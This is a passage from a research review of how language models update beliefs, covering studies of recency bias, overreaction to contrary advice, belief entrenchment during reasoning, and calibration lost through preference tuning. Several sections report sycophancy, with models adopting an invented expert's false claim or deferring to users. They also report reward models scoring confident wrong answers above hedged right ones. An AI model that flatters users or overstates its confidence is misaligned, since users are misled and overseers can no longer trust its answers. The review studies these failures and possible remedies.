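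Even after the models had seen every point, their predictions and confidence could depend on the order in which the points arrived. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, ended in the same state whatever the order. Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the others. The models recovered least when this point came late. That is consistent with a recency bias, but a late point also left fewer supporting points to correct its effect.

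Recency is much stronger in a study of repeated choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times and, after each choice, showed them what both options had paid. In one task, option A paid 6 in a random half of the rounds and option B paid 9 in the other half. B pays more on average (4.5 against 3), and the previous round's result doesn't help predict the next.

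In a chat format, both models chose whichever option had given the higher reward in the previous round effectively 100% of the time. People's choices matched that rule 58% of the time. Following this rule earns an average of 3.75 per round, so the models gave up half of B's advantage over A. When every prompt listed the full history, their choices still matched the rule 87% to 88% of the time.

Rare losses had an equally brief effect. In another task, one option usually gave a reward of 1 but occasionally a loss of 10. The models avoided it immediately after a loss, then mostly returned to it one round later.

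Over all four tasks, GPT-4o mini's choices in the chat format fitted a rule of staying with an option after a gain and switching otherwise better than the rule of following the last winner. Both rules use only the latest round. Both models date from 2024 and answered with a single letter, so current reasoning models may do better. The researchers also measured choices rather than beliefs, and a small change in belief can reverse a choice.

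### Base models and tuned models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared base models with their tuned versions on a sequence of 100 coin flips. They modelled each language model as keeping a running count of heads and tails, and shrinking both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the flip is heads, or + 0 if it is tails

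tails ← γ × tails + 1 if the flip is tails, or + 0 if it is heads

probability of heads = heads / (heads + tails)

With γ = 1, every flip counts equally. With a smaller γ, the latest flip makes up a share 1 − γ of the total count after many flips. The researchers found the γ that best fitted each model's predictions.

| Model | γ, base | γ, tuned | Latest flip's share, base | Latest flip's share, tuned |
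|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

Every base model already discounted older flips. Tuning strengthened this discounting in Llama and Gemma but weakened it in Mistral. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) fitted a similar discount factor to the same three families, using die rolls and draws from a bell curve. They also found discounting in every model, but they report that it was stronger in the tuned versions, which conflicts with the coin result for Mistral.

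Discounting older data was partly the right response in both studies. The coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest, and Zhang and colleagues' data also changed abruptly halfway through. A model that assigns some probability to such a change should rely more on recent data. A low γ may therefore reflect sensitivity to change, and only a test with an unchanging source could show that it is an error.

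In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) placed an invented expert's false claim at different positions in a prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the expert's wrong answer.

| Model | Claim earlier | Claim later | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 34% | 36% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 67% | 76% | 9.6 |
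| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 50% | 60% | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 76% | 85% | 8.7 |

A claim was more persuasive in all four models when it came later in the prompt. Tuning increased this effect in Llama 3 but not in Llama 3.1, although the tuned Llama 3.1 had less room to rise. It is unclear how far the claim moved, because the paper's main text places the earlier claim before the question, while its appendix places it after the question but before the expert's biography.

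None of these comparisons separates SFT from preference training. Igoe and colleagues' results don't either, because Qwen3 was already tuned when they began. The claim that preference training causes recency is therefore untested. The discounting in base models shows that some recency comes from earlier training.

Preference training could plausibly add to recency bias. Raters usually judge only the last reply in a conversation, and they will easily notice if it ignores the latest message but may not notice if it neglects something the user said ten messages earlier. Reward would favour close attention to the latest message, and a model could carry this habit over from requests, where the latest should usually prevail, to evidence, where it should not. This is only a hypothesis. SFT could teach the same habit, since its examples also show an assistant replying to the latest message.

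Researchers could test this hypothesis on checkpoints from open recipes such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 by giving each checkpoint the same evidence in different orders and varying which item comes from the user. If the hypothesis is right, the last item should carry more weight after preference training than after SFT alone, even when it doesn't come from the user. A stronger test would train two copies of one SFT model on preference pairs, placing the decisive fact early in the conversation for one copy and in the latest message for the other. If models learn to favor recent evidence because raters judge only the last reply and overlook earlier facts, the first copy should favor it less, provided its raters checked those earlier facts.

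## Unequal response to favourable and unfavourable evidence

A model may respond more strongly to favourable evidence than to equally strong unfavourable evidence, or the reverse. Evidence can be favourable in at least three senses: it may support the answer a model has already given, be good news for the people concerned, or show that a choice the model made turned out well. These senses can conflict. For example, a sign that a patient is recovering is good news, but it counts against a model's earlier prediction that the patient would decline.

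### Evidence against an earlier answer

When a user objects, the assistant's earlier answer is normally still in the conversation, so its response may reflect both the objection and that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these two influences in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave each. They then repeated the question with advice from a fictitious second language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. In half of the conditions, they also replaced the first answer with "xx", so the model had no record of its choice, a condition that experimenters cannot create in people.

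Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average, although this gave it no new evidence about the city. After contrary advice, the model changed its answer 85% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. In an easy task, the model changed a wrong answer presented as its own 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so simple copying does not explain the effect either.

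When its first answer was hidden, the model gave far too much weight to contrary advice. For three stated levels of advice accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues found the initial confidence at which the model changed its answer half the time. At that confidence, the advice lowers the model's belief in its first answer to about 0.50, so the initial odds equal the likelihood ratio the model assigned to the advice.

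| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct likelihood ratio | Confidence at which half of answers changed | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.96 | 24 |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no more accurate than a coin flip, and the prompt included this fact. When the adviser disagreed, the model still changed half of the answers it had held with a confidence of 0.77.

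Over all levels of accuracy, the model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal Bayesian's after contrary advice and 1.1 times as far after supportive advice. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers calculated these ratios from probabilities, although they plotted some results in log-odds. Suppose a model starts at 0.90, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and the model gives all advice twice the proper weight. Its confidence would move 2.6 times as far as it should after disagreement but only 1.3 times as far after agreement, because it can rise by at most 0.10. A model that overweights all advice equally can therefore appear to overweight mainly contrary advice.

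In an ordinary conversation, where the first answer is visible, the two errors offset each other. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. A test that always shows the model its earlier answer would miss most of the overreaction to contrary advice.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their initial answers were visible. GPT-4o overweighted contrary advice too, but OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to check this for o1-preview. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF is one possible cause of the sensitivity to contrary advice, and propose testing models that have not had it. They also argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain their results, since it would not make a model more likely to keep its own answer when that answer is visible.

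### When models fail to give way

In other tests, models do keep their answers when they should change them. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about invented objects, then facts that confirmed or defeated a conclusion. The table shows the difference in each model's accuracy between confirming and defeating facts, for questions where the model had just accepted the conclusion.

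| Model | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 1 |

When given a fact that undermined its conclusion, GPT-5.1 correctly revised the conclusion only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of these facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time.

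Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the gap could also come from a tendency to repeat the previous answer. After a confirming fact, the right answer is the one the model has just given, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100% on confirming facts and 0% on defeating ones, without favouring either kind of evidence.

These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. In their study, an adviser named the other option, whereas in DERELAB the model had to work out what a new fact implied. The DERELAB questions also came in a continuing chat, so the models could probably see their earlier answers, and seeing its earlier answer made Gemma 3 less likely to change it. Written reasoning almost removed the gap in Qwen3-32B, so much of the failure may come from not connecting the new fact to the conclusion.

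A model's earlier estimate can also influence its later ones when the evidence has not changed. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. When they kept the patient's current measurements fixed and raised only the number in the model's supposed previous assessment from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average.

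Some influence is reasonable, because the model did not know that the researchers had invented the number. But including a model's real previous assessments made 46% of later estimates less accurate and 30% more accurate. It also increased the average error of each of the eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

### Entrenchment during reasoning

A model can also reinforce its initial view while it reasons, before it receives new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner should not be able to predict the direction of its own next update, and *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to test for such reinforcement.

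Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.80 and is about to read a report that is right 80% of the time. It should expect the report to support the claim with probability 0.68, which would raise the model's belief to 0.94, and to oppose the claim with probability 0.32, which would lower the belief to 0.50. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.80. If the model expected its belief to be higher on average after reading the report, it should already have raised it.

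To calculate the score, the researchers fit a straight line over many questions:

change in belief = constant + M × prior belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score:

M = Cov(change, prior) / Var(prior)

If the average change in belief is zero at every value of the prior, then the covariance between the change and the prior is zero, and so is M. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Unlike the calibration slope, M can be computed without knowing which claims were true.

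He and colleagues applied it to six models on three kinds of question: event forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assigned a belief after every step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores.

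The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.10, two claims that start at 0.20 and 0.80 move about 0.06 further apart in a single step, and the effect can accumulate. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely reduced the average, from 0.075 to 0.072. Debates between two copies of a model produced less entrenchment than a single line of reasoning.

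A positive score does not always mean faulty reasoning, because the zero average holds for the reasoner's own expectations, and holds in real data only if the initial beliefs are also calibrated. Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on claims that are true 90% of the time, and at 0.30 on claims that are true 10% of the time. Good reasoning should push these beliefs further apart, which gives a positive score. In forecasting, however, setups with scores further from zero had less accurate forecasts, which is hard to explain if the models were only correcting underconfident initial beliefs.

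A one-sided argument could also have raised the score by persuading the judge, because GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer of the reasoning. Belief scores from other judge models and two human evaluators correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but the same arguments could have persuaded them too.

### Good and bad news

*OptimismBench* looks for a tilt toward good or bad outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked models separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their measure, called Skew, is

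Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

with both probabilities in percent. They call a positive Skew optimism and a negative one pessimism. They compared eleven base models with their tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
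| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Some comparisons are weak because the base models often failed to give a readable answer. Only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models were usable, and only 11% of those from the Mistral base model. The Llama 3.2 pairs do not have this problem and show the largest rises among the Llama pairs.

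The more serious problem is that Skew does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% has a Skew of +20, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 70%. A positive Skew means only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, and call it "joint inflation". The eleven pairs are good evidence that tuning changes how consistently models assign probabilities, and that the direction of the change differs by model family, but they do not show that tuning makes Llama optimistic or Qwen pessimistic.

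Even an accurate measure of optimism on these scenarios would capture a model's existing bias rather than its response to evidence, because the model receives no new information between the two questions. A model could overestimate every chance of success by ten percentage points and still respond equally to good and bad news.

Another of the benchmark's tests comes closer to measuring updating. The researchers added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, such as one saying that a student had answered several practice questions correctly. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, encouraging sentences raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points, and discouraging ones lowered it by 7 to 10. This looks like a stronger response to good news, but the encouraging sentences may have been better evidence, because the researchers did not match the sentences for strength.

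Zeng and Zhang matched good and bad news more closely and found the opposite pattern. They gave Qwen3-8B the same patient and previous assessment each time, with new measurements that were either worse or better. The strongest version changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and the flow of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. The table shows the average change in the estimated risk of ventilation, in percentage points.

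| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.43 | 11.66 | 4.78 |
| Moderate | 30.86 | 18.72 | 12.14 |
| Strong | 45.21 | 25.55 | 19.65 |

When the researchers repeated the old measurements, the model kept exactly the same estimate 97% of the time, so it was not just reacting to any new message.

An estimate of 20% can rise further than it can fall, so Zeng and Zhang also divided each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%. After this adjustment, the model responded slightly more to improvement than to worsening when the evidence was subtle (a difference of 0.03), but more to worsening when it was moderate (0.06) or strong (0.16).

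This adjustment does not treat equally strong evidence equally. From a prior of 30%, evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 moves the estimate 47% of the way to 100%, while evidence that divides them by 4 moves it 68% of the way to 0%. A model that weights both kinds of evidence equally would therefore appear to favour improvement at any prior below 50%. The asymmetry toward worsening was largest, at 0.32, among patients with the lowest previous estimates, so comparing log-odds would probably make the asymmetry look stronger for them.

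But equal changes in a measurement are not necessarily equally strong evidence. An oxygen saturation of 96% can fall by 7 points, which is alarming, but it cannot rise by 7. A breathing rate of 18 breaths a minute can rise by 14, but a fall of 14 would be an emergency rather than an improvement. The researchers kept all values within physiological limits, which must have made some improvements smaller than the matching deteriorations. Patients already at low risk have the least room to improve, and the asymmetry was largest for them. To establish a bias, researchers would need the likelihood ratio of each change, estimated from what happened to similar patients.

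### Outcomes of the model's own choices

An earlier experiment found that a model learned differently from its own choices than from someone else's. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 play imaginary slot machines. They described its choices with a standard model of learning in psychology, in which each outcome changes the expected reward from a machine, V:

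new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

The learning rate α is the fraction of the difference between the actual and expected reward that the player adds to its expectation. The researchers fitted one rate for outcomes that were better than expected and another for outcomes that were worse. Claude's rates were 0.87 and 0.10, respectively. If a machine pays either 0.50 or nothing and the expected reward is 0.25, a win would raise the expectation to about 0.47, while a loss would lower it only to about 0.23.

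When the prompt also showed the payout from the machine Claude had not chosen, the pattern reversed for that machine, and Claude learned more from its bad outcomes than from its good ones. Both results favour the choice Claude had made. When the prompt said someone else had made the choices, a single learning rate for good and bad outcomes fit Claude's responses best.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in these games. The networks had never seen human text or raters' preferences, yet they developed the same three patterns. Unequal learning can therefore be a good strategy in such games, and finding it in a language model is not evidence of a fault or of preference training.

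The learning rates are also inferred from choices and do not measure beliefs directly. A player that tends to repeat its last choice would keep returning to a machine after a loss, and this habit could produce a misleadingly low fitted learning rate. Other language models may not share the pattern either. Both models in Horowitz and Plonsky's choice tasks avoided an option right after a rare loss, which a player with a learning rate of 0.10 for bad outcomes would seldom do.

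### The part played by preferences

Only Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with tuned ones, and their comparison covers SFT as well as preference training. The Qwen and Llama developers both used preference training, yet Skew moved in opposite directions in their models, so preference training has no single effect on it. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's rewards emphasize truthfulness more and Llama's emphasize helpfulness more, but they did not test this. The tilt also does not look like sycophancy, because in the two models they checked, it changed by less than 2 points when the scenario concerned the user or the user's friend instead of a stranger.

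Raters' preferences are a more plausible cause of the overreaction to contrary advice. Raters favour responses that agree with users, and a model could learn from this to defer to any adviser. The overlap between deference to users and deference to other sources suggests as much. Kumaran and colleagues' method needs only the probabilities of two answer letters, so it would also work on base models and on the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3. If preference training is responsible, the weight given to contrary advice, measured in log-odds, should increase more between the SFT and DPO checkpoints than the weight given to supportive advice.

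The evidence suggests that user ratings are not a major cause of entrenchment. Before OpenAI finished withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, He and colleagues tested it. Its Martingale Scores for ordinary reasoning were 0.016 on forecasts and 0.070 on contested opinions, while a version from a week later scored 0.002 and 0.067. The two tests used different prompts, so the small differences mean little, but a change in training that made the model conspicuously more agreeable did not make it much more entrenched.

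## Confidence, hedging and decisiveness

Training can make a model more confident in an answer without changing which answer it favours. Accuracy tests don't detect this, because the model still gives the same answers. But the model will then need more evidence to update away from that answer.

### How reward changes the strength of a belief

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability q and answer B otherwise, and A is right with probability p. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

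qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Let p be the probability that answer A is rewarded and q the probability that the model gives it. Whenever p is above 0.5, the average reward rises with q, so the best policy is to answer A every time, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. With p = 0.7, a model that answers A 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that always answers A earns 0.70.

Text prediction works differently. If A is the actual continuation with probability p, the model's average score is

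p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = p. The model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose training triples the log-odds of an assistant's prior beliefs. Its probability that the Danube flows through Bucharest falls from 0.20 to 0.015, and its answer is still no. A source that is right 90% of the time then says that it does. The original assistant would move to 0.69 and change its answer, but the trained one moves only to 0.12. It now needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 64, rather than 4, to reach even odds.

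This assumes that training doesn't change the weight of new evidence. Tuning often raises that weight too, and if the weight also tripled, the assistant would end at 0.92 instead of 0.69.

### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the standard reference for the loss of calibration in tuned models. It used calibration curves, which plot a model's confidence against how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites it for a possible explanation, that RLHF can collapse a model's probabilities onto a few outputs. That paper also compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased. A tuned model can therefore give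 different answers to two phrasings of the same question and be highly confident in both.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models from four families. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

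According to their explanation, if a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering the probability of its most likely answers would improve its prediction score. Training on text should find such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. Training on rewards doesn't guarantee this. In one Mistral 7B lineage, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

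Factors other than reward can also disturb calibration. Base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned in writing before answering. On grade-school problems they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

SFT can also make calibration worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose from 0.25 in the base model to 0.48 after SFT on one set of instructions and to 0.31 after SFT on another. Gemma 2 and Mistral changed much less. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for other tokens, reduced Llama's error to between 0.11 and 0.15. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers questions like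 those in the training data, so it does not rule out SFT making calibration worse in this way.

Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of training on 22,267 trivia questions. They measured the entropy of the first token of each answer, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The third column of the table converts this entropy into the equivalent number of equally likely tokens. The last column covers answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

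| Stage | First-token entropy | Equally likely tokens | Share of very confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 38 | 4% |
| SFT | 2.82 | 17 | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 9 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1.94 | 7 | 13% |

About half of the fall in entropy happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the model had trained on any comparisons. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about the number of confident errors and even about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

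DPO can keep making a model more confident for as long as training continues. Its loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, and a single label records only which answer won, not how often it would win. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes over the same data, the model's calibration error rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.41 after the last.

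A more confident model may also detect fewer of its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its errors when it checked its work. After two kinds of DPO training, it flagged 44.7% and 46.3%.

The usual fix after training is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's log-odds by one number. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as widely used and often more effective than label smoothing. It would exactly undo a uniform tripling of the log-odds, but it cannot correct for training that sharpened some beliefs more than others. Another option is to ask tuned models to state their confidence as a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which this stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

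### Reward for confident wording

Reward models also respond directly to stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers that people had already compared and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if people had rejected the answer.

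*One Bias After Another* reports a similar test using words instead of numbers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained the hedge. The reward models may have learned this from raters, who also mark down hedging.

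This bias does not always reach the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues used one of the same five reward models to train an already tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and its stated confidence did not change. When they added a penalty for length, the answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They argue that optimisation pressure had moved from length to confidence.

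### Calibrating the reward

Leng and colleagues found that models gave a range of confidence scores after SFT, but mostly high ones after RLHF or DPO. They proposed two changes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm often used for RLHF.

The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on answers with confidence scores attached. It learns to prefer the high score on an answer that people chose and the low score on one that they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

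adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 point below, the signs reverse.

The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning.

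| Questions | SFT | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Both remedies gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO on all six datasets, with similar accuracy and similar scores on a test of general conversation. A version of the first remedy for DPO also reduced calibration error.

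The comparison between SFT and ordinary PPO is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsened calibration, but Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six sets, and its accuracy rose on all four. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, so on CommonsenseQA its confidence rose from about 93% before PPO to 94% after, which was less than the rise in its accuracy. In Mistral 7B, PPO raised the error on five of the six sets, by less than 2 percentage points each time.

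The remedies mostly lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Leng and colleagues measured how well confidence separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the tests in the table, the two remedies scored between 0.49 and 0.61. They make a model less overconfident on average, but its confidence is still a poor guide to which beliefs it should give up easily.

PPO-C shares a flaw with the simple reward for right answers. Its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a fully optimised model would state complete confidence whenever it expected an above-average reward, and zero confidence otherwise. A proper scoring rule, by contrast, gives the highest expected reward for stating an honest probability.

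### A world where the right belief is known

Real models' priors are unknown, so researchers can rarely say how sure a model should have been. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, in which a player must, for example, open a locked chest with a key or a hammer.

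Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In some games the lock has changed, so that only the hammer works. If this happens with probability ν, the probability that the lock has changed after the key has failed k times is

π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k]

Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5. With ν = 0.05, the probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%.

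The player in the training games tried the key first, then switched to the hammer with probability π(k). A base model that learned the games perfectly would hedge the same way, and the actual base models came within two percentage points on average. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finishing the game in time and 0 otherwise.

| Failures of the key | Correct belief that the lock has changed | Base model chooses hammer | After reinforcement learning | Better choice |
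|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |

Both changes improved the model's choices. On the last attempt after two failures, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 35%, so choosing the hammer more often wins more games. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player.

The new probabilities are worse if read as beliefs. Between the first failure and the second, the base model's odds of choosing the hammer grew by a factor of about 4.5, close to the correct 5. After reinforcement learning, they grew by a factor of about 30. Read that way, the trained model's probabilities would suggest that it underreacted to the first failure and overreacted to the second. The model may still represent the correct posterior internally, but the researchers did not test this.

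### When the right choice is rare

Reinforcement learning did not make these models stick with a failing key as long as they already tried the hammer often enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then changed the training games so that the player seldom switched to the hammer in time. When the player switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch if the algorithm compared attempts in small groups. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training cut the hammer's already low probability by a quarter to a half because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

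This happens because GRPO, the training algorithm, scores each attempt against its group's average, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. The researchers used the base model to estimate how many groups would contain at least one win with the hammer. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training at the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the number predicted from this count.

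In a preliminary test of OLMo 3 7B, the final model switched tools after one failure more readily than the base model did, but post-training had also made its priors differ much more in strength. The final model switched 95% of the time where its prior was weak and 74% where it was strong. It played whole games too poorly for the researchers to repeat the reinforcement learning experiment.

### From outcomes to preferences

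The reward in these games depends on the outcome (whether the chest opens), and no rater judges how the model sounded. Three of the lessons should still apply to preference training, though not with the same strength.

A reward that depends only on the chosen answer does not encourage accurate probabilities, whether it comes from a game or a rater. Reinforcement learning from ratings also cannot reinforce a reply that the model never writes. If an SFT model almost never makes a small, well-judged concession, raters will have few to reward. This limit is weaker for DPO, which can learn from replies that other models wrote. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model should preserve more of its hedging. RLHF normally includes such a penalty, but the main experiments did not.

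The improvement in choices does not carry over to training on ratings. The game rewarded the hammer only when it worked, so training pushed the model toward the better bet. Ratings can reward agreement or confidence even when the answer is wrong, and training on them would then make the model decisive in the wrong direction. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this game and training recipe.

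Training on comparisons need not make a model more decisive. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. The model gave accurate probabilities for 12 possible outcomes. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

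The model's most likely outcome stayed correct about as often as before, but 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability moved to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. The entropy of its predictions rose to about 1.4, compared with 0.53 for the true probabilities. More comparisons did not help, because the shift matched the optimum the researchers had calculated before training. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, one that accounted for how the judge chose, avoided the shift.

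The cause is that an outcome can win comparisons without being probable. Suppose a cube lands on a target 90% of the time, falls off the table 10% of the time, and never stops just beside the target. In a comparison between "beside the target" and "off the table", the first is closer to the truth 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry training therefore pushes the model to give an impossible outcome more probability than one that happens 10% of the time.

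This experiment used one small model, one task and an artificial judge, and it trained the outcome probabilities directly, without the starting-model term in ordinary DPO. Still, it found that beliefs flattened, the opposite of the sharpening in the puzzle games. Flattening would make a model give up a well-supported answer too easily, while sharpening would make it hold on to an answer too long.

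## Training signals that reward good updating

Rewarding a model for its choice of answer does little to make its probabilities accurate. Several groups have instead trained models on the probabilities themselves. This requires a target for what the model should believe after seeing evidence. The target can come from the model's own estimates, an exact Bayesian calculation, the eventual outcome or the model's earlier belief.

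### Agreement with the model's own numbers

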